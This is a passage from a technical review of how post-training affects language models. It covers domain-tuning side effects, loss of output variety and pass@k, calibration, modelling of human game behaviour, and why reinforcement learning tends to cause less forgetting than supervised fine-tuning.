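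The gains are smaller than they look. OLMo-2's exam gain shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.7 with a grader that accepts more answer formats, because the original model often gave its answer in a form the strict grader couldn't parse. Longer answers also tend to score higher on HealthBench, and adjusting for length reduces Apertus-70B's gain there from 9.9 points to 4.6. EuroLLM-22B's 16-point rise on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, is the most misleading, because the share of its answers that the grader couldn't parse fell from 41% before medical training to 2% afterwards.

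Higher exam scores again did not mean better advice. MedGemma gained 7.3 points on the exams but did not improve on HealthBench. The researchers' own version of Gemma scored almost 7 points below MedGemma on the exams, yet language-model judges preferred its answers to difficult patient cases slightly more often than MedGemma's, though the difference was not significant for one of the three judges. The judges had agreed moderately well with clinicians on earlier pairs of answers to the same cases, but this agreement was measured only on pairs where the clinicians were unanimous.

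General knowledge can also decline. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) reports results from tuning Qwen3-1.7B on finance, medicine and law. The "General" score is the average of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a school science test.

| Field | Specialist test: start → SFT → new method | General: start → SFT → new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 34.2 → 61.5 → 59.5 | 57.8 → 50.4 → 55.2 |
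| Medicine | 63.2 → 75.8 → 74.2 | 58.1 → 51.7 → 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 → 82.0 → 80.1 | 59.3 → 53.5 → 58.4 |

The SFT and new-method columns start from the same model. The new method, which uses a specialised teacher made from that model, kept most of the specialist gain and avoided most of the general loss. The starting model's general score should be the same in all three rows, but it varies by 1.5 points, so the smallest losses may not be real. This variation is too small to explain the losses of about 6 to 7 points from ordinary SFT.

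### Losses that exams miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) at Thomson Reuters and several universities looked for a wider range of side effects. They trained seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights, separately for law and medicine. Instruction tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them from the relevant field, and DPO used 126,000, 40% of them from the field. Each run made one pass through its data.

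The researchers then tested the models on 28 benchmarks, which they divided into three groups:

- **What a model can do** when the prompt suits it. This covers knowledge, reasoning and use of a supplied text, and whether these hold up when a question is reworded or in another language.
- **What a model does by default**. This covers whether it answers or refuses, how much relevant information it includes, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
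- **How reliably it carries out instructions**. This includes keeping to constraints and output formats, using tools, citing sources and remembering commitments from earlier in a conversation.

They report relative changes:

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score. A drop of 8.2 points is a 16.4% loss for a model that started at 50 but only 10.3% for one that started at 80, so the measure makes strong models look more stable.

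Some of the largest changes did not show up on common benchmarks. After training on law, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Even its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by less than 1% under every method. Thede and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may not match the aims of the training data, which came from mixtures developed for industrial use.

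#### Shorter answers, less information

Families differed more than sizes did. These are the average changes after instruction tuning on law:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage (share of a reference answer's main claims included) | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
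| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Coverage fell most in the model families whose answers became much shorter. A short answer has room for fewer of the claims in the reference, so the models may well have been able to produce the claims they left out. Results from DPO after instruction tuning support this explanation, because Llama's 14.1% loss of coverage became a 4.8% gain. DPO also reduced Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

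Some of the losses don't fit that explanation. Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mainly in mathematics and code, while Qwen stayed stable. Llama's scores across languages fell by as much as 29.4%.

Some changes that count as forgetting may be improvements. In one test, the researchers cut the question off the end of a long prompt and measured how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. Gemma's score fell by 54.9%, but refusing may be the right response when the question is missing. Many lawyers would also welcome shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that whether such a change is harmful depends on how the model is used.

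#### Instruction tuning against DPO

DPO caused much less loss than instruction tuning across all the measures. The two methods used different amounts of data and different learning rates in the main experiments, so the researchers ran a comparison that matched these and the share of specialist data. The average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with instruction tuning. The examples still differed, since DPO needs a rejected answer as well as a preferred one.

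Nor did DPO simply teach the models less. On LegalBench it improved the 8-billion-weight Llama model by 15.4%, compared with 9.6% for instruction tuning. In medicine, the better method depended on the skill:

- On a test of whether a biomedical passage claims causation or only correlation, instruction tuning improved all seven models, by at least 14.6%. DPO made two of them worse, one by 44.7%.
- On patients' questions, a language-model judge compared each trained model's advice with that of the model it started from. The instruction-tuned models won only 9% to 42% of the comparisons, while the DPO models won 69% to 89%.

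The second result favours DPO partly because its training data contained preferences about medical advice. Even so, the instruction-tuned models had become better at a medical classification task and worse at giving advice that the judge rated highly, and an exam score alone would have shown only the improvement.

#### General data caused losses too

Further post-training seems to have side effects whatever its subject. Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models on Tülu 3's general data instead of the same amount of specialist data and found no consistent advantage. The general data caused slightly more loss in mathematics and reasoning but less in coverage. Mixing general examples into the legal data had similarly uneven effects.

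They also tried averaging the trained weights with the original ones, and training only small added matrices (LoRA). Both methods reduced the losses, but also reduced the gain in law.

CapTrack does not measure what capabilities a model loses when it is first trained from a base model into an assistant, because all seven models were instruction-tuned before the experiment. Their developers had already put far more effort than the experiment did into training them to follow instructions and answer at a useful length. A further 60,000 examples could easily disturb those behaviors, though the same examples might have improved them in a base model.

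### What frontier mathematics can show

In 2026, post-trained models proved major open conjectures. Such a proof requires more depth than any exam in this field, so post-training doesn't rule out specialist depth. These results are evidence against the claim that an assistant must be a shallow version of its base model.

We can't tell from the proofs whether post-training reduced any of the models' abilities, because the proofs come from the finished models and the leading companies don't publish the base checkpoints needed for a comparison. Better pretraining could have made both the base and finished models more capable while post-training weakened some abilities. Post-training may also have supplied most of the ability to complete a long proof.

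A proof shows what a model can do at its best but, unlike a benchmark score, not how often it succeeds, since the proof may have come after many failed attempts. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL with verifiable rewards, whereas no program can check whether a contract protects a client or whether a patient has understood medical advice.

Frontier models don't lead on every specialist medical test. Chen and colleagues' medical model, with only 27 billion weights, scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The smaller model was trained specifically for medicine, so its higher score doesn't prove that general post-training damaged GPT-6 Astra's medical ability. To find out whether it did, OpenAI would have to test GPT-6 Astra's base model on the same cases, with prompts suited to a base model.

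## Accuracy, variety and calibration after post-training

A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts can help a mathematician who has a proof checker, but it will rarely help someone who asks only once. Post-training mainly improves the first attempt. It makes answers that earn a high reward more likely and others rarer, so the model gives its most common answer more often. This raises its score when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, asking again helps less than it did before post-training.

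### Less variety in the text

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this narrowing in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF, and had each version write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no clear difference.

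The RLHF summaries were also better. As judged by GPT-4, they beat human-written summaries more often than the SFT summaries did, even for news articles, which the summarizing model had not trained on.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both quality and variety fell, even though a larger penalty ought to preserve variety. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective doesn't predict this result, so real training must depart from that solution in some way.

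The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in general instruction following, though their measures work better for short texts than for long answers.

### One attempt or many

Variety matters most when a model gets several attempts. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over $N$ problems

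$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Researchers don't know $p_i$, so they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@5 is about 45%.

Suppose model A solves every problem with probability 0.3 per attempt. Model B solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and the rest never.

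| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | All 10 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 51% | 97% | under 0.001% |
| B | 45% | 49.5% | 50% | 17% |

B is better on an exam that allows one answer, but A is already ahead with two attempts. A is therefore the better choice for a programmer who can run every attempt through automatic tests, while B is better for a patient with a question about a drug, because nobody will check ten answers to find the right one.

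It isn't obvious that rewarding right answers should turn a model like A into one like B. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal solution changes a success probability of $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This is higher than $p$ for every problem the model sometimes solves, so pass@k would rise for every $k$.

Real training works from small samples. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time and training samples eight answers to it. All eight will be wrong 85% of the time. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing about that problem when all eight rewards are equal. Updates from easier problems still change the shared weights, and they can reduce the 2% success rate towards zero.

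### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL with verifiable rewards only makes a model more reliable at what its base model can already do. They gave base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

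In a controlled run, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | 821 held-out problems | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
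| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, accuracy had more than doubled but pass@256 had barely changed. Most of the narrowing came later, when the model was improving much faster on its training problems than on new ones, so overfitting to a small training set may partly explain it. The choice of algorithm also mattered a little. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems.

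The evidence that training added few new abilities is stronger. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the 7B base model solved 23 when it had many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Even when the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, the trained model still trailed at large $k$. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did expand the range of problems the model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek R1's output beat its base model at every number of attempts.

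#### Lucky guesses

Critics replied that pass@k at large $k$ gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only problems that a model answers correctly in at least a set share of its attempts. With the share set at 50%, model A from the example above would score zero and model B 50%. This is a good measure of reliability, but it can't show whether the base model could already find a solution, because it excludes rare successes.

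*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. Another language model checked the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B and of a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model often reached right answers through flawed steps, while the trained model's score stayed high even under the strictest check.

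Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems each one solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess will rarely pass a full set of tests. Guessing probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' lead in mathematics.

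#### Later evidence

Two studies from 2026 traced individual gains back to the starting model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, judged by its most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, and got them right 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt. The study still concludes that long enough training can modestly improve reasoning.

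Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, which had already had some post-training. When the limit on answer length was tight, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within it. Problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed only 3.5% of them, or about five. Nearly all the models had 7 billion weights or fewer, so larger training runs on larger models might add more.

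Some reported losses are also unconvincing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may reflect a single problem. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when it started directly from a base checkpoint and lowered it slightly when it followed SFT.

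### Agents that always or never succeed

Mathematics and code are common in pretraining data, so a base model may know many solutions in advance. It has probably seen far fewer examples of an agent using tools over many steps. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, therefore tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three sets of agent tasks, with up to 128 attempts at each task. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

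| Tasks solved in 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The two versions look much like models A and B. Post-training made the model completely reliable on a quarter of the tasks but more than tripled the share it never solved. The base version overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. With the 4-billion-weight Gemma, the base version had not caught up after 128 attempts, so narrowing did more harm to the larger model than to this one.

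To make the base models competitive, Oh and colleagues gave them a simple system prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. These changes raised the base models' average pass@32 on one of the three test sets from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up, because the same changes lowered their scores. They also ran with long reasoning switched off, although people would normally use it for hard tasks.

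The researchers summarise the change in a "sharpening tax", which measures how much less a model benefits from retries after post-training. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. It can be positive even if the post-trained model solves just as many tasks, because a model that succeeds sooner gains less from retries. If post-training raised the success rate on every task from 50% to 90%, the model would do better with any number of attempts, but the tax would still be positive.

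Some of the narrowing is avoidable. In further training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Oh and colleagues raised the sampling temperature for puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it for easy ones.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban | pass@1 | pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| With adjusted temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 |

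The adjustment recovered about two thirds of the lost pass@128 and improved the first attempt as well.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

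ECE stands for expected calibration error. Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are its accuracy and average confidence.

Sharpening can worsen calibration without changing any of a model's answers. Suppose a model chooses between two options with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. If training squares the odds, its confidence rises to 84%. It still picks the same option, so its exam score doesn't change, but its calibration error rises from zero to 14 points.

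OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probability it gave to each answer letter as its confidence. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. But average exam scores hardly changed, and GPT-4 improved greatly after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions.

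Other evidence supports this but is also old. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which calibration worsened during tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, warns that RLHF can skew a model's probabilities towards its more likely answers. These findings may not apply to current models. A model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before it writes the answer letter, so the letter's probability is a poor measure of its earlier uncertainty. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, which rewards it for recognising uncertainty.

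### Predicting what people will do

A narrower model may also be worse at representing people, who don't all behave in the way a rater would approve of. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

- **Bargaining.** Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
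- **Persuasion.** Over 20 rounds, a seller recommends products of varying quality and a buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation.
- **Negotiation.** A buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players choose at the same time, for 10 rounds, whether to cooperate or betray each other (the Prisoner's Dilemma), or which of two options to coordinate on when each prefers a different one.

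The people were in fact playing against language models or strategies taken from those models. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the game so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. The version whose probabilities correlated better with the human choices won the comparison. The researchers ran the same comparison on matrix games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

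| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, and post-trained models won most of the others. The result can reverse within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. (They also led in the first round of negotiation and persuasion, by margins small enough to be chance.)

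Shapira and colleagues attribute this to raters' preference for cooperative and fair answers, which leads post-training to move a model towards how people ought to behave. Real players bluff, bear grudges and retaliate in long games, but stay closer to textbook theory in one-shot games, as post-trained models do. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, compared with 0.28 for base models. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62.

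Overconfidence could explain part of the base models' lead. If a post-trained model assigns 99% probability to a choice that people make 60% of the time, its correlation with their decisions can fall even though it correctly predicts the more common choice. But overconfidence would also lower the correlation in one-shot games, where post-trained models did better than base models.

The prompt format accounts for some of the margin. Base models won almost ten to one when each version had its usual format, and about five to one when both had the same format, whether plain text or the chat template. The 235 comparisons are also not fully independent, because 97 involve Qwen models. The researchers counted fewer than half of the possible comparisons, because they dropped pairs in which either model put too little probability on the available choices or neither predicted people well.

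The post-trained models did better in one-shot games and lotteries, which suggests that post-training changed which behaviour they predict from people. If it had simply damaged their understanding of games, they should have done worse in every setting. For simulating voters or customers over repeated interactions, the base model is probably the better starting point, even though it is harder to prompt.

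## Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers, but it often damages skills outside the training data less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematics lowered general scores, but direct reinforcement learning did not. The leading explanation is that SFT trains on answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives.

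### Outside answers and the model's own

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_\beta$ is the person or model that wrote the example answers. $A(x,y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ is than other answers to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each example answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model samples. On-policy training uses the model's own current outputs, and off-policy training uses anything else.

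Suppose a question has two correct answers. The base model gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.1 and wrong answers 0.5. If all the training examples use B, SFT pushes the model towards always answering B. A reward that treats both answers as correct gives no reason to prefer B. The KL divergence of the model $\pi$ from the base model $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

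A model that drops the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B doubles their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, so its divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69. This is the smallest possible divergence for a model that never gives a wrong answer. A model that always answers B has a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that supervised fine-tuning can disturb earlier predictions even when every example is correct, because it fits the examples' style as well as their content.

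Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct solution. Real training only approximates this. The model samples A four times as often as B, so the first small update raises A's raw score four times as fast. If this continued until the model always answered A, the divergence would be 0.92, still far below 2.30, although the model would no longer vary its answers.

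The direction of the divergence matters because its value changes when the two models are swapped. The proof uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, as in the example, but the paper's rule for predicting forgetting uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the base model's answers. That direction is infinite for both models in the example because they give wrong answers zero probability. If each model instead put 1% of its probability on wrong answers, and the second also put 1% on A, the divergence would be 1.61 for the proportional solution and 3.20 for the second model, so the proportional solution is closer to the base model in either direction.

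### Forgetting against KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct results, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 supplied the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

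Both methods improved the new skills, but SFT lowered the old scores, most steeply in mathematics, while reinforcement learning barely changed them. The researchers found the same tradeoff when they repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models of 7 billion and 14 billion weights. The methods also differed in this way when a robot model that could already open and close drawers learned to pick up a can.

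Language models were too expensive for the hundreds of runs needed to find a cause, so the researchers used a small image network. They first trained it on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. For each even digit, the network could name any even digit, and for each odd digit, any odd one, so "0" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

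When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the digit task, the results of both methods fell along one curve with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. On the digit task, the size of the weight changes gave an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activity gave 0.52 to 0.55. KL divergence in the opposite direction gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction.

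The researchers then created ideal SFT labels by drawing each one from the correct digits in proportion to the starting network's own probabilities, like the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. In this task, forgetting depended more on which correct answers were used for training than on the algorithm.

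Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own outputs, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on chemistry with a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers. It preserved old skills about as well as the full method. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers, but took them from outside sources, behaved like SFT.

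### A weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the SFT examples, and reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. The table gives the change in points on the trained task, then the average change on the others.

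| Model and trained task | SFT: trained / other tasks | Reinforcement learning: trained / other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
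| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT also weakened conversational ability. The Llama model started with a 41.6% win rate on AlpacaEval. After SFT on the three tasks, its win rates were 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%, while after reinforcement learning they stayed between 41% and 43%.

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that omits the advantage calculation also forgot little. But that algorithm raised Llama's Countdown score by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for the standard algorithm, so the model may have forgotten little partly because it learned less.

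Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line accounts for 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve in *RL's Razor*. But the 0.52 correlation pools 18 results from three tasks with very different scales. KL divergence reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 61 on the other two. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the published numbers is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the others, though each task has only six results.

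Much of that agreement comes from reinforcement learning having both low KL divergence and little forgetting. KL divergence is a worse guide to which of two kinds of SFT forgets more. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with SFT on correct answers written by the starting model, and in four of six comparisons the version with the larger divergence forgot less.

This second kind of SFT also fits the theory poorly. Sampling from the starting model and discarding wrong answers keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so the examples should be close to ideal. But after this training on MMLU, the Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers had the model being trained generate new examples at the start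 of each pass through the data.

#### Which prompts to measure

*TMS* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting in terms of KL divergence on prompts from the old tasks:

$$|\text{change in score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old tasks}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)}\Big]$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and the divergence is 0.02 on every old prompt, the score can change by at most 0.2, or 20 points. A large divergence does not always cause forgetting, because the model may have changed its wording but kept its answers correct.

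Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, which is more practical because nobody can list everything a language model could do before. The theorem gives no guarantee for divergence measured this way. A model could change very little on chemistry questions and still change a lot on French sentences. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why divergence on the new task disrupts performance on old ones.

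Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that helpfulness and safety scores fell as fine-tuning on GSM8K moved models further from their starting point, though larger models lost less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which measures distance differently, reports that two models moved almost equally far but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

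Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model as *RL's Razor* and a similar science task. Their reinforcement learning model kept more old skills than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads they had identified as important in the original model, compared with 52% for SFT. But the reinforcement learning began from the SFT model, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a second training stage, not the difference between the two methods when both start from the same model.

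### Own outputs or smaller steps

SFT and reinforcement learning usually differ in whose answers they train on and in how much they change the weights at each step. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights much more in every layer, and suggests that reinforcement learning might forget more than SFT if it made the larger updates.

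Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested this by rerunning part of Chen and colleagues' experiment. They still ran SFT on the same outside answers but lowered the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in each pass through the data, which helps make up for the smaller steps caused by the lower learning rate.

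| Model and trained task | Original SFT: trained / other tasks | Gentler SFT: trained / other tasks | Reinforcement learning: trained / other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

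Gentler SFT settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. On MMLU, the larger model also learned more with them. Reinforcement learning still preserved old skills better in the small model. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues searched for SFT settings that preserved old skills but ran reinforcement learning with one configuration per case.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. It reduced forgetting, but the model could not reach the same score on the new task even after ten passes. They did not report combining the lower rate with smaller batches, which may explain why the conclusions differ.

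Gentler settings also do not fully explain the results in *RL's Razor*. Its range of SFT settings included a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16, the combination that worked for Joshi and colleagues on MMLU with the 8-billion-weight Llama, yet SFT still had a worse tradeoff than RL. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with the 3-billion-weight model used in *RL's Razor*.

#### Changing only who writes the answers

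In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a cleaner test. They trained small models to match larger teachers' next-token probabilities on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Either the teacher or the small model wrote the text on which their probabilities were compared, and everything else could stay the same.

The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. These results were similar regardless of who wrote the training text. With one of the two loss functions tested, the model scored almost as well on the trained tasks at the lower rate as at the higher one, so it had not avoided forgetting by failing to learn.

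This is strong evidence that training on a model's own outputs isn't enough to protect its old skills. It is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher guided every token, while a reward usually scores a whole answer. The small models also had at most 1.5 billion weights. Training on their own text did, however, improve their performance on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle.

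Joshi and colleagues found that training on the model's own outputs still had an advantage in law. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen the correct example guides each token. After training on US bar exam questions, the SFT model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older tasks, while the self-distilled model gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The two methods had similar results on chemistry and tool use.

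In the bar exam results, specialist training again reduced instruction following. IFEval fell from 73.3 to about 50 with both SFT and self-distillation, while MMLU hardly changed. SFT lowered the MATH score by 19 points and self-distillation lowered it by 2, so training on the model's own outputs preserved mathematics much better than instruction following.

#### When reinforcement learning forgets too

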